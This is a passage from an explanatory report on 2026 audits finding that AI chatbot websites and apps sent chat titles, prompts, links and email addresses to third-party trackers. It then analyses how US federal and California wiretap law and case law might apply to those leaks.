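Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026. They asked the 25 general chatbots about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. They asked each of the 17 specialised tools an ordinary question and a sensitive one. On the health tools, the sensitive question described anxiety and asked about medication, and on the legal tools it concerned the user's immigration status.

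| | 25 general chatbots | 17 health, legal and education tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average requests per prompt | 540 | 353 |
| Average requests to trackers per prompt | 118 (22%) | 140 (39.7%) |
| Different tracker domains | 153 | 106 |
| Sent a title to a tracker | 13 | 8 |
| Sent the exact prompt to a tracker | 4 | 5 |

Twenty chatbots leaked titles and eight leaked prompts word for word. The category totals add up to 21 and nine because they include iAsk, an AI search service, twice, once as an education tool and once for its companion mode, which offers emotional support. The count of 42 chatbots includes it only once. Two of the general chatbots, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, leaked only a character's name.

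The specialised tools sent 140 requests per prompt to trackers, compared with 118 for the others. The share of their requests that went to trackers was almost twice as high, but mainly because they made far fewer requests of other kinds.

The list of leaking chatbots also doesn't correspond to popularity. The Stony Brook team found no title or prompt leaks from Copilot, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI or Perplexity. ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Character.AI are on the list, as are much smaller services such as ZenoChat and Writesonic. Saying that half of all chatbots leak would therefore tell a reader little about how many users were affected.

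#### Four companies

More than 70% of the general chatbots' tracker traffic went to four companies. Google received over 40%, Microsoft 12.2%, ByteDance (the Chinese company that created TikTok) 8.6% and Meta 8.3%. Google was present on every specialised tool, and Google, Meta and Microsoft together received more than 70% of those tools' tracker traffic.

The ranking changes when the count includes only requests that contained a title or prompt. Google received 230 of these requests from eight general chatbots, and Meta received about 55, also from eight. Microsoft received fewer than 15, though that figure may be too low if the Stony Brook team missed compressed Clarity data.

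Request counts also exaggerate how much a company learned. Each time a user submitted a prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it. These requests repeated the same question, so the count reflects the number of tags the page ran more than how much Google learned. The count also doesn't determine whether repeated transmissions are separate violations, which is a legal question.

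#### Health and legal tools

The survey's most troubling examples come from the specialised tools. Bekos and colleagues report a leaked health prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". They refer to health "platforms", but their table of leaks lists only one health tool, iAsk's companion mode. On this evidence, the other six health tools did not send titles or prompts to trackers. Health tools made the fewest tracker requests, an average of 124 per tool, and about 3% of these requests contained a title, a prompt or an email address.

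The paper's text also reports that legal tools transmitted prompts about the user's immigration status, but its table lists AI Lawyer and TheLawGPT as sending only titles. The leaked text may therefore have been the chatbot's summary of the question. A summary would still reveal that the user had an immigration problem, but the difference could matter in a case about whether the tracker received the user's own words. AI Lawyer sent its titles to Meta and ByteDance and accounted for nearly all the leaking requests in the legal category.

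Education tools leaked the most. Five of the seven sent titles to trackers, and about 24% of their tracker requests contained a title, prompt or email address. SciSpace, a tool for finding and reading research papers, accounted for roughly four-fifths of those requests. One heavily tracked site can dominate a category this small, so the percentages describe the sampled tools, not health, legal or education chatbots in general.

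The team has published its analysis scripts and its traffic logs for all 42 platforms. Another expert can use them to check the doubtful entries, and both sides in a lawsuit can examine the same logs from those two weeks in May.

### Why audits of the same chatbot disagree

The third team, in Madrid, tested nine services from Spain in May 2026. Rijo reports that it tried three answers to the cookie banner (ignoring it, refusing and accepting) and used guest, free and paid accounts. Its prompts concerned medical conditions. Pilot runs gave the same result each time, so the team analysed each combination once. For five of the nine services, its results differ from those of the American teams:

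| Chatbot | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Identifier | Title, to Meta | Identifier, to Datadog |
| Claude | Identifier; a keyword in the title, to Intercom | No title or prompt | Identifier, to Datadog |
| Grok | Identifier | Title, to Google | Title and link, to Meta and TikTok among others |
| Gemini | Title, to Google's own analytics | No title or prompt | Title |
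| Le Chat | No title, prompt or identifier | No title or prompt | Title |

The findings on ChatGPT most likely differ because the studies tested it at different times. IMDEA's results, published on 4 May, showed ChatGPT sending conversation titles and links to Google Analytics for people signed in to free accounts, whatever they chose in the cookie banner. According to Zahn, the team's later paper found that only Grok, Gemini and Le Chat passed on titles. Between those two sets of results, Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT sending titles to Meta, but the trackers were gone by the time of their tracing experiment. OpenAI apparently changed its tracking at least once that spring.

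The account's email address may also have played a part, since ChatGPT was one of the chatbots that sent far more under a Gmail address. Paying seems to matter less, as Cornelißen reports that the Madrid team found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. The team left out enterprise plans, so the result doesn't extend to employers who buy ChatGPT for their staff.

The effects of consent and country are harder to separate. In Spain, Grok sent data to Meta and TikTok only if the user had accepted non-essential cookies. The Stony Brook team also accepted cookies in its American test but found titles going only to Google. Grok may have loaded different trackers for American visitors, or xAI may have removed some before that test. Refusing cookies in Spain reduced tracking but did not end it. Cornelißen reports that trackers on four of the nine services kept collecting data after refusal,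 and Rijo reports that 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. An American court should be wary of both figures, because companies often show European visitors a different banner and load different code for them.

The teams report different results for Gemini because they define a third party differently. Oliveira and colleagues count Google, Microsoft and Meta as third parties even on their own chatbots, so every service they tested contacted at least one. Jazlan and colleagues don't count Google as a third party on Gemini, so Gemini's titles are missing from their third-party results. The broader definition is more informative for someone worried about advertising, since the data reaches an advertising business whether or not that business runs the chatbot. The narrower definition is probably more relevant in a wiretap case, because a defendant can argue that Google was a party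 to its own user's conversation.

The teams also define a leak differently. The Stony Brook team counts titles and prompts but not links or identifiers, so its list omits any chatbot that sends only identifiers. This explains most of the difference between the teams' findings on Claude. It does not explain the keyword that the Davis team found in a title sent to Intercom, because the Stony Brook team counted Intercom as a recipient elsewhere. Either Anthropic changed the site within a few weeks or one team's search missed something.

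None of these explanations fully accounts for Le Chat. The Davis team may have stopped recording before the title appeared, but the Stony Brook team moved between chats and still found nothing.

Audits that disagree in this way are still useful. A positive result is strong evidence because text the auditor invented has appeared in a request to a named company. A negative result shows only that the search detected no leak from one account, on one day, in one place. A defendant who cites another team's negative result as a rebuttal should therefore have to show that the two tests matched on date, account, country and consent.

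### What the traffic leaves out

A traffic log ends when the request leaves the browser, so none of the audits shows whether Google or Meta stored a title, matched it to a profile, used it to choose an ad, or deleted it on arrival. Zahn reports that the Madrid researchers stress they have no evidence that recipients read conversations.

In an indirect test, the researchers placed links in their own chats and waited to see whether anyone opened them. Cornelißen reports visits to links in Grok chats. A visit is good evidence that some person or program had read the chat, but it does not show which of the companies with access was responsible, or whether a stranger had found the public page. Perplexity also opened such links itself, so an auditor has to rule out the chatbot before blaming a tracker.

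The lack of evidence about how the data was used has led to an argument over how to describe the findings. IMDEA Networks announced in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that trackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity were "potentially exposing data about users' conversations and activity". In *LeakyLM*, a blog post that shares its name with the IMDEA web page it criticises, ndurner objects that for ChatGPT and Claude the evidence covers links, titles, identifiers and similar data. Outsiders could not open the chats. Only Grok and some Perplexity settings leaked links to pages that others could read.

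The objection is fair when a headline claims that chats have leaked in full, and it can help anyone drafting a complaint avoid overclaiming. It is less persuasive for chat titles, because a company can learn from a title what a chat was about without ever opening the chat.

The audits have another gap that matters more in court. They describe invented users on a few days in the spring of 2026. A plaintiff who used ChatGPT the previous autumn needs evidence from that time, when the site may have run different trackers with different settings. The chat company's records of when it added and changed each tag can supply some of that evidence, and the tracking company's logs can supply the rest, if it kept them.

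## Who can read the chat and tie it to a person

A company that receives the chat title "Employer access to rehab records" learns that someone asked about this. To identify that person, it needs an identifier from the same request or an earlier one, and to read more than the title, it needs a way to open the chat. On some chatbots, it can get both without much difficulty.

### From a browser to a name

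A long-lived cookie, such as Google's `NID`, lets a tracker group the chats from one browser into a single profile. Bekos and colleagues call such a profile pseudonymous because it is tied to a number rather than a name. It stops being pseudonymous when the same company gets the user's email address, which can happen at sign-up, before the first chat.

When the woman who asked chat.example about her rehab records created her account, the Meta Pixel on the registration page could have sent Meta her hashed email and her `_fbp` cookie value. When the pixel sends Meta the chat's title the next morning, the request contains no email but includes the same `_fbp` value, so Meta can look up the hashed email it received with that value earlier.

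Suppose she registered as `test@example.com`. The tracker's code would first put the address into lower case and remove any spaces. It would then apply SHA-256, a common hash function, and send this:

`973dfe463ec85785f5f95af5ba3906eedb2d931c24e69824a89ea65dba4e813b`

Meta can compute the SHA-256 code of every Facebook account holder's email address and look for the one that matches the chatbot user's 64-character code. If she used the same address for Facebook, the match identifies her profile. A shop or clinic that reports that address to Meta sends the same code, so Meta can connect her activity there with the chat. A company that has never had her address can also hash a long list of addresses and look for a match. This takes little time, since one graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 codes a second.

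Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the same point in a July 2024 post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, and told companies not to claim that hashing makes data anonymous.

Matching can also fail or identify the wrong person. An email address that someone uses only for a chatbot may match nothing. A cookie identifies a browser, so if two people share a computer, a tracker may attribute one person's questions to the other. A defendant can reasonably ask for proof that a particular plaintiff's data was matched to that plaintiff.

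Some chatbots sent users' email addresses unhashed. On Character.AI, Jazlan and colleagues found that Sentry received the user's email address, along with an instruction to record the IP address. Statsig received the email, account number, IP address and browser description with each event. The researchers say ordinary error monitoring needs neither the email nor the IP address. Advertising tools more often received the hashed form. Perplexity sent it to Singular, a marketing measurement company, and SeaArt sent it to TikTok in a field named `eb_email`.

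The IMDEA researchers saw the sign-up sequence on Grok. TikTok's pixel collected a hashed email on the login page and linked it to TikTok's cookie. The same pixel also sent TikTok chat titles and links.

Android's equivalent of a cookie is the advertising ID, a code that different apps on a device can read. A company that receives the same ID from two apps can tell that both are on the same phone. Cornelißen reports that Copilot's Android app sent this ID to Adjust, which measures app advertising. Claude's app sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection service. Fraud detection is a more ordinary reason to identify a device than advertising, but Sift Science still learns where the user was.

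### How often one company received both

Bekos and colleagues found that, of the 13 general chatbots that sent a chat title or prompt to a tracker, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in readable or hashed form. Eight sent both to the same company. For six of those eight, the researchers could see how the company would link the two, because the chat data and email address arrived in one request or in separate requests with the same identifier.

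| What happened to the email and the chat | Chatbots | Companies that received both |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | Writesonic | Google, Meta, Microsoft, ByteDance, Mixpanel, Unifyintent |
| Same request | You.com | Google |
| Separate requests with a shared identifier | ChatOn | Google, Microsoft, Amplitude |
| Separate requests with a shared identifier | DeepSeek | ByteDance |
| Separate requests with a shared identifier | Manus | Meta, Amplitude |
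| Separate requests with a shared identifier | ZenoChat | Google, Meta |
| Same company, no shared identifier | Kimi, PolyBuzz | Google |
| Different companies | Character.AI, ChatGPT, QuillBot | none |
| No email sent to a tracker | Genspark, Grok | none |

Six is the figure to rely on in court, because for Kimi and PolyBuzz, Google would have had to connect the requests by IP address or browser fingerprint (the combination of settings that makes a browser recognisable). That is possible, but it is a probabilistic guess rather than a visible link. PolyBuzz is also a weak example because the title contained only a character's name.

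The figure of 11 is more likely to mislead, because it includes three chatbots that sent the user's email address and the chat to different companies. ChatGPT, for example, sent the email address to Google and the chat's title to Meta. Neither company could connect the two from those requests, though Meta might still have recognised the user through a cookie. The IMDEA team had earlier seen ChatGPT sending titles to Google Analytics in Spain. If the same account's email address was reaching Google at that time, Google had both, but no published test recorded Google receiving both at the same time.

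The counts may also be too low. Jazlan and colleagues found that Clarity on Genspark collected the user's name and email from the page along with the text of the chat, but their summary table doesn't list an email there. If the finding is right, Microsoft received all three in the same recording, and the counts change from 13, 11, 8 and 6 to 13, 12, 9 and 7.

The Stony Brook method also leaves out chatbots that sent a user's email address along with only a link, as Claude did to Intercom and Perplexity did to Datadog. Intercom and Datadog work for the chat companies, so these transfers are less alarming than sending the same data to an advertising network, though either would probably surprise a user.

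The figures for health, legal and education tools need a similar correction. All eight entries that leaked a title or prompt also sent the user's email address to an outside company, and seven sent both to the same company. The table by Bekos and colleagues shows a direct connection for only two of the seven, although they describe this overlap as allowing a one-to-one link between the conversation and the person. AI Lawyer put the title and email address in the same request to Meta and ByteDance, and SciSpace's requests to Google, Amplitude and Intercom had a shared identifier. For the other five, Google received both with no visible connection between them.

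Legal and education tools mostly hashed the user's email address. The health tool that leaked an address sent it in readable form, so the recipient didn't need to match a hash to identify it.

### Who can open the link

The IMDEA team investigated what a recipient could do with a chat's link, first on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity and later on Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Meta AI. Oliveira and colleagues found 44 outside organisations across the nine services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed links, titles, prompts or screenshots. Rijo reports that 34 of the 44 were advertising or tracking services, of which 11 appeared on both websites and apps, 15 only on websites and eight only in apps.

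Links were the most commonly leaked data. According to Cornelißen, five websites sent them to a total of nine trackers, and three of the five did so without the user's consent to cookies.

If a service doesn't check who is opening a chat, the link works like a password. The defaults that the team found in May were:

| Service | Chat without an account | Chat in an account | What the user can change |
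|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Anyone with the link can open it | Anyone with the link can open it | Restrict access, but a link already shared keeps working until the user revokes it for that chat |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the link can open it | Only the owner can open it | Allow named people or everyone |
| ChatGPT | Only the owner can open it | Only the owner can open it | Share the chat |
| Claude | Not available | Only the owner can open it | Share the chat |

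Grok's default was the most dangerous because its site also sent those links to trackers. The user had done nothing that looked like publishing a chat. Cornelißen reports that the links were still public on 10 September 2026, nearly five months after the researchers wrote to xAI.

Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April 2026, days after a class action named both companies. Removing the pixel cut off one recipient but did not change who could open a link, and the September study found that guest chats were still public. When signed-in users made a chat public, Perplexity kept the same link, so a tracker that had received the link while the chat was private could open it once the user had shared the chat with a friend.

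#### Shared pages

On all nine services, anyone can open a shared chat without signing in. Users probably expect this, but they are less likely to expect outside companies' code to be running on the shared page. Cornelißen reports that nine outside companies were present on these pages and could see the whole conversation.

Grok again disclosed the most, through its preview fields. The address of the preview screenshot followed a pattern based on the identifier in the share link, so someone with only the link could find the image. Zahn reports that the latest prompt also went to the trackers.

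People who share a chat by link may expose it to more readers than they intended. In July 2026, shared Claude chats appeared in Google's search results. This can happen without a tracker, so a plaintiff whose chat was public in this way will have trouble showing that a tracker exposed it.

#### Whether anyone did open one

The test links that the IMDEA team placed in its Grok chats received 70 visits over hours to days, from 70 different IP addresses in 14 countries. This looks more like an automated system that changes its address for every request, or several systems, than one person clicking out of curiosity. Perplexity fetched the test links in its chats even when the prompt told it not to.

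ndurner complained that the May report was too dramatic, but the researchers had conceded in it that they "do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". Narseo Vallina-Rodríguez, one of the researchers, limited his warning in the IMDEA Networks announcement to "some cases" where a link was enough to open a chat. His colleague Guillermo Suárez-Tangil named Grok and Perplexity.

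The report's technical claim about Grok holds up because trackers had working links to the chats, whether or not anyone used them. The 70 visits make it a little more plausible that someone did, but they aren't evidence that Meta, Google or TikTok did. A complaint against Grok's owner can allege that trackers were able to read the chats, but one against OpenAI or Anthropic should be limited to the titles, identifiers and emails that were actually sent.

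### Refusing cookies, paying and blocking

When the IMDEA researchers refused non-essential cookies, some of the trackers stopped. The ones that continued included some of the most revealing:

| Service | Stopped after refusal | Continued after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Meta Pixel, Datadog and server-side forwarding | Intercom, with the name, email and page address |
| Grok | Meta, TikTok and server-side forwarding | Google, with the title and link |
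| ChatGPT | Nothing reported | Google Analytics, with the title and link, on free signed-in accounts |
| Perplexity | Nothing reported | Datadog, with the email and link, and Singular, with the hashed email |

These are the results from May, and ChatGPT's have changed since. Rijo's figure of 80.8% of third-party services staying active after refusal is hard to interpret because it counts a service that displays a map the same as one that receives a chat's title. Refusing cookies kept Claude users' data from the advertising companies, but Google still received the subject of every chat from Grok users who refused. Clicking "reject" should at least make a consent defence harder to raise, whether or not clicking "accept" amounts to legal consent.

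Paying for a subscription made little difference in the September study, although ChatGPT's earlier leak to Google Analytics had affected only free accounts. The trackers on these sites mostly served the companies' own marketing and maintenance, and a company still wants to know which of its ads brought in a paying customer.

Using a chatbot without an account does more to hide a person's identity than to keep the chat private. There is no registration email to send to third parties, but the cookie and IP address remain. On Grok and Perplexity, anyone with the link could read a guest's chat, so guests had less control than account holders over who read it. It's hard to recommend using an account or going without one unless you know the service.

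An ad blocker should stop much of the traffic in these studies. Bekos and colleagues write that blocking the scripts would have prevented the leaks they observed, since each one started with a script in the browser. They inferred this and did not test it with a blocker. A blocker has no effect on server-side forwarding, and it may let a support widget through because the site's help function depends on the widget. Blockers are normally browser extensions, which don't work inside phone apps. The blocker itself can also read the chat page, so it is worth choosing carefully.

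### Private chats

Several chatbots offer private or temporary chats that don't appear in the user's history. Two of the research teams appear to disagree about whether trackers receive data from these chats. Jazlan and colleagues tested the private modes of seven services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Le Chat and Alibaba's Qwen) and saw no content or identity reach a third party. In the Q&A published with their May report, the IMDEA researchers told users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity that the leaks applied whether or not they had used "private or incognito mode".

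The Davis team repeated its pregnancy-test prompt in a private chat on each service and searched the traffic as before. Contact with outside companies fell sharply, to 13 pairs of chatbot and outside domain. The domains belonged to Datadog, Google and Mapbox, a maps provider. Gemini and Le Chat contacted no third party. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Qwen did, but none of their requests contained the prompt, a title, a chat link or the user's details.

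This is probably because a service that doesn't save a chat has less need to give it a title or a permanent address, which were what trackers usually collected.

The IMDEA statement has less evidence behind it. The team says it varied the privacy mode in its tests. It lists the conditions under which each leak occurred, such as accepting cookies or having a free account, but no entry includes a result for a private chat, so readers cannot tell which leaks the team observed in private chats.

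Test dates explain only a small part of the disagreement, since both teams appear to have tested in April. Perplexity dropped the Meta Pixel on 3 April, so a test later that month could not have found it in any mode. The Davis result therefore doesn't disprove the allegation in the Perplexity lawsuit that incognito chats leaked before 3 April.

The teams may also have used the words differently. "Incognito" is Chrome's name for a browser window that starts without the user's cookies and deletes new ones when it closes. The site's scripts still run in that window, and a user who signs in can be identified again. If the IMDEA team's statement covered such windows, both findings could be correct.

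The Davis team also recorded private chats differently, starting only when the private session began and leaving out everything that had happened in normal mode. On Le Chat, Intercom's widget had sent the user's name and email as soon as the normal page loaded. A user who lets that page load before switching to a private chat may already have identified themselves to Intercom, although Intercom would not learn what they asked in the private chat.

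On this evidence, a chatbot's own private mode was the most effective setting, and the claim that it made no difference is unproven. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one session on each of seven services, with a single prompt and no return visits. Perplexity was an exception in one respect, since a user could share an incognito chat but could no longer unshare it after leaving incognito mode.

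### What the privacy policies leave out

A user could look for the trackers in the chatbot's privacy policy. Jazlan and colleagues compared all 20 policies with the traffic they had recorded. Every policy disclosed that the company might collect and use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but the level of detail varied widely. The policies for Claude and OpenRouter, a site that gives access to many companies' models, listed most of the outside companies present and described the data those companies received.

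ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving readable text from their users' chats. This is arguably worse than naming nobody, because readers will reasonably take a list of companies to be complete, whereas a phrase like "service providers" at least makes clear that the recipients are unidentified.

Bekos and colleagues found more direct contradictions. Several policies stated that the company did not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising, while advertising pixels on the same site collected chat titles or prompts. The researchers suspect an oversight. That would matter if a court had to decide whether a company meant to mislead users, but it would not make the policies more accurate.

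The policies were also vague about what counted as data. According to Suárez-Tangil, they mention trackers and business partners but "never clearly state that actual user conversations are part" of what the companies share. Many users would see little difference between a company sharing their question and sharing a summary of it, though a lawyer for the company might argue that a title or a link is not a conversation.

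The notices shown with private chats had the opposite fault. They explained how long the company would keep the chat and whether it would use it for training, but they didn't mention trackers, even though private chat seems to have been the setting that best protected users from tracking.

On 15 August 2026, OpenAI added a reference to third-party trackers to its privacy policy. Cornelißen reports that the IMDEA researchers left open whether their work prompted the change. In a lawsuit, either side relying on the policy needs the version in force when the plaintiff was using ChatGPT, since a plaintiff who stopped in June never saw the new wording.

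## Wiretap claims under federal and California law

A chatbot user who can prove that Meta received the title of a chat must also show that a law forbade it. Most plaintiffs turn first to the federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Legislators wrote both to stop people from listening in on telephone calls, so judges must now decide what words such as "intercept" and "in transit" mean on a web page.

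Judges disagree about almost every element of a wiretap claim, and which disagreement matters depends on what was leaked and who received it. A session replay tool that copies a chatbot's whole reply clearly captures what the chatbot wrote, but the tool's vendor can argue that it was only working for the chatbot's owner. An advertising company can't easily argue that, but it may have received only a chat's identifier.

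### What each law forbids

Section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a federal offence to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication. Section 2510, part of the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications*, defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. Contents include any information about the communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". An electronic communication is almost any transfer of writing, images or data over a network, so a chatbot prompt should count even if no human reads it.

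Section 2511 also covers people who get someone else to intercept communications, but in *Peavy v. WFAA-TV* (2000), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that private plaintiffs cannot sue under that provision. A federal claim is therefore easier to bring against the tracker than against the chat company that installed it.

CIPA reaches the chat company more directly. Judges read section 631 of the California Penal Code as four clauses. The first covers tapping a telephone or telegraph line, the second reading a message in transit, and the third using what someone learned that way. The fourth covers anyone who helps with the other three, and plaintiffs use it against website owners. A claim under the fourth clause requires that a tracker broke one of the others. Judges mostly confine the first clause to telephones and apply the second to the internet, so most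 web cases are about the second and fourth.

| Provision | What the plaintiff must prove | Whose consent excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, section 2511 | Someone intentionally acquired the contents of a communication with a device | One party's, unless the purpose was a crime or tort |
| CIPA section 631 | Someone read, or tried to learn, the contents of a message in transit, or helped another to do so | Every party's |
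| CIPA section 632 | Someone intentionally used a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication | Every party's |
| CIPA section 638.51 | Someone installed or used a "pen register" or a "trap and trace device" without a court order | The user's |

### Contents or record

The Wiretap Act and section 631 protect the contents of a message but not record data, such as who sent it and when. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to amend CIPA, notes that the Ninth Circuit gives "contents" the same meaning under both laws. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, so its rulings bind the judges who hear most of these cases.

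The Ninth Circuit's main ruling on what counts as the contents of a communication is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014). Zynga made games that people played on Facebook. When a player clicked on a game or an ad, the browser automatically sent another company the player's Facebook ID and the address of the Facebook page they had been viewing. The court held that this was record data, not contents. It defined contents as the message a person means to convey, excluding information about the message that is generated by sending it. The court added that an address containing someone's search terms might be different.

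Six years later, in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), the same court considered Facebook's buttons on other companies' websites, which let Facebook see what its members were reading even after they had logged out. The judges wrote that a full web address can reveal a person's interests and questions, and they contrasted it with the data in *Zynga*. They wrote this while discussing whether members expected privacy, though lawyers often cite the case as holding that detailed web addresses are contents. On the wiretap claims, the judges ruled only on who was a party and left the other elements open.

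Trial judges have since gone further. In *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation* (2022), the judge treated log-in buttons and descriptive addresses containing words like "colitis" as contents. *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023) treated search terms and a person's activity in an app as contents, but not contact details or location. Judges now tend to focus more on what the captured words reveal than on the field that carried them. Under that approach, the result for each chatbot leak would depend on what it revealed.

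A prompt that appears in the page's address, as on You.com, is easier to classify as contents. A defendant can argue that an address is routing information whatever words it contains, but the *Zynga* judges treated search terms differently, and a prompt usually reveals more than a search term. Perplexity's addresses include only part of the user's question, so whether they hold contents may depend on whether that part reveals the subject.

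It is less settled whether a title generated by the chatbot counts as contents. "Employer access to rehab records" fits the federal definition well because it is almost entirely information about the conversation's meaning. The chat company can respond that the user didn't write the title and that it is the kind of by-product *Zynga* excluded. But the by-products in *Zynga* were an ID and a page address, neither of which summarised anything. A plaintiff can also argue that the title is itself a message, because the chatbot sends it to the user to read. The plaintiff seems to have the better argument, though it doesn't extend to a placeholder such as "New chat" and would be hard to make for a title that contained only an invented character's name.

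An opaque identifier, like the ones ChatGPT and Claude sent to Datadog, is probably record data, because the facts are close to those in *Zynga*. Grok complicates this because anyone with the link could open the chat. The *Zynga* plaintiffs similarly argued that an advertiser could use a Facebook ID to look up a player's profile, and the court rejected the argument. But a Grok link led to the conversation itself rather than to a profile page. A plaintiff would still have to explain how a company acquires a conversation by receiving a link it never opens. Evidence that a particular tracker opened the link would change the case, but the visits to IMDEA's test chats don't provide it.

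Displayed text is the clearest case. The prompts and replies that Microsoft Clarity copied on Genspark are plainly not record data. Its recordings of Copilot had no readable text and would probably count as record data, so the outcome depends on how the site's owner sets up the tool.

### Who counts as a party

A party to a conversation does not wiretap it, and the chat company is a party to its users' chats. The dispute is therefore over whether the tracker is an outsider listening in or a tool the chat company uses.

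Session replay vendors won an early victory in *Graham v. Noom* (2021). Noom, a weight-loss service, used a replay tool from FullStory. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, much like a tape recorder that Noom had switched on. The complaint did not allege that FullStory had used the recordings for itself.

In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer of the same court, the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley, declined to follow that reasoning. A man had filled in a form on an insurance website while an outside vendor's software recorded him. Breyer pointed out that Section 631 has a separate clause on using the information obtained, so a plaintiff suing over the reading of a communication should not also have to prove use. He asked instead whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes. Breyer still dismissed the claim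 because the man had sued too late, but allowed him to amend it.

*Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to an AI product. Google's software listened to customer-service calls at companies such as Verizon, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agent. Google argued that its software was only a tool. The judge let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models, whether or not it had done so.

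The capability test has been gaining support in that court, but all three decisions come from trial judges, and another judge can choose either test. The choice matters most for Clarity, Intercom and Datadog, which work for the chat companies. They are probably tools under *Graham*, but under *Javier* the answer depends on their contracts, so a plaintiff should look for any term that lets the vendor improve its products, train models or combine data from different customers. A vendor that has given up those rights in writing is in a much better position.

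Advertising companies have a weaker argument because they use the data in their own business. They have instead argued that the browser sent them their own copy of the data, which made them a party to that message. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in the Facebook case, holding that a company does not become a party by secretly duplicating someone's request to another website. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had accepted it in *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement* (2015). The same chatbot leak could therefore support a federal claim in San Francisco but not in Philadelphia.

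On Gemini and Copilot the tracker and the chatbot belong to one company, which can say that it was simply a party throughout.

### Was the message in transit?

Section 631's second clause covers reading a message "while the same is in transit" or while someone is sending or receiving it in California. The Wiretap Act doesn't use those words, but in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), a case about a pilot's private website, the Ninth Circuit read a similar limit into "intercept" and held that acquiring a message from storage is not interception.

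Two rulings in 2025 made the requirement that messages be read in transit the most promising one for defendants to contest. *Gutierrez v. Converse* resembles the chatbot cases because it involved customer-service chat on the shoe company's website, which ran on Salesforce software. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because the plaintiff had no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit or tried to. Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately that section 631's first clause doesn't apply to the internet and that updating the law is the Legislature's job. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other judges.

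In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, the plaintiff sued a treatment provider over the Meta Pixel on its website. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the provider without a trial because undisputed evidence showed that Meta did not read or try to learn the contents of the data while it was in transit. Meta processed the data only after it arrived. "The language of CIPA is a total mess," Chhabria wrote, and he urged the Legislature to start again. According to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground*, he took no position on what a new law should allow.

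His reading would defeat nearly every suit over a pixel, since a tracking company's computers can hardly analyse data before they receive it. Plaintiffs answer that the copying happens while the user is communicating with the site, and that this is enough. Judges have often accepted that argument when deciding a motion to dismiss. *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that claims under section 631, section 638.51 and the Wiretap Act all survived in *Krzyzek v. OpenX* (January 2026), a suit against an advertising technology company. In May 2026 another judge in the same court allowed a section 631 claim over an alleged back door that let Meta's Android apps link browsing to Meta accounts. Plaintiffs now often get past a motion to dismiss but then struggle to prove what the tracker did and when.

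Wiretap claims depend partly on how the browser works. Richards argues in *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation* that complaints tend to oversimplify this, citing the recent dismissal of a Wiretap Act suit against the insurer Blue Shield of California. The criticism has some force for chatbots, because a pixel usually sends a new request of its own rather than capturing the original message in transit. A complaint that describes each step, as Bekos and colleagues did in their tracing experiment, gives a judge a firmer basis for a decision than the word "intercepts" alone.

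The wiretap analysis also depends on the type of leak. You.com's trackers sent the prompt to Google as soon as the user submitted it, so the copying and the conversation overlapped. When a user reopens an old chat, the words may be months old, so the plaintiff has to rely on the new transmission, in which the chat company sends the title and text to the browser again. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity copied the prompt from the input box. If it did so before the user pressed Enter, a defendant could argue that there was not yet any message to intercept.

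#### Server-side forwarding

The requirement that a message be intercepted in transit is hardest to meet when the chat company forwards data from its own server. The user's message has already reached the company, which is a party to the conversation, so sending the tracker a copy looks like disclosure rather than wiretapping.

A plaintiff's best precedent is probably *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), in which a tax agency employee had secretly set his supervisor's email account to forward him every message. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected his argument that the copying came too late to be interception because the messages had already arrived, noting that the copies went out almost instantly. A plaintiff could say the same about Grok's `sent_3_chat_messages` event if xAI's server passed it straight to Meta and TikTok. But xAI, unlike the tax employee,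 was a party to the communication, so a federal plaintiff would still need the crime-tort exception even if the forwarding was instant.

A chat company therefore faces a weaker wiretap claim if it sends a conversation's title to Meta from its own server than if it sends the same title through the user's browser. Other legal theories, such as breach of contract, don't require interception in transit and fit this kind of leak better.

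### One party's consent or everyone's

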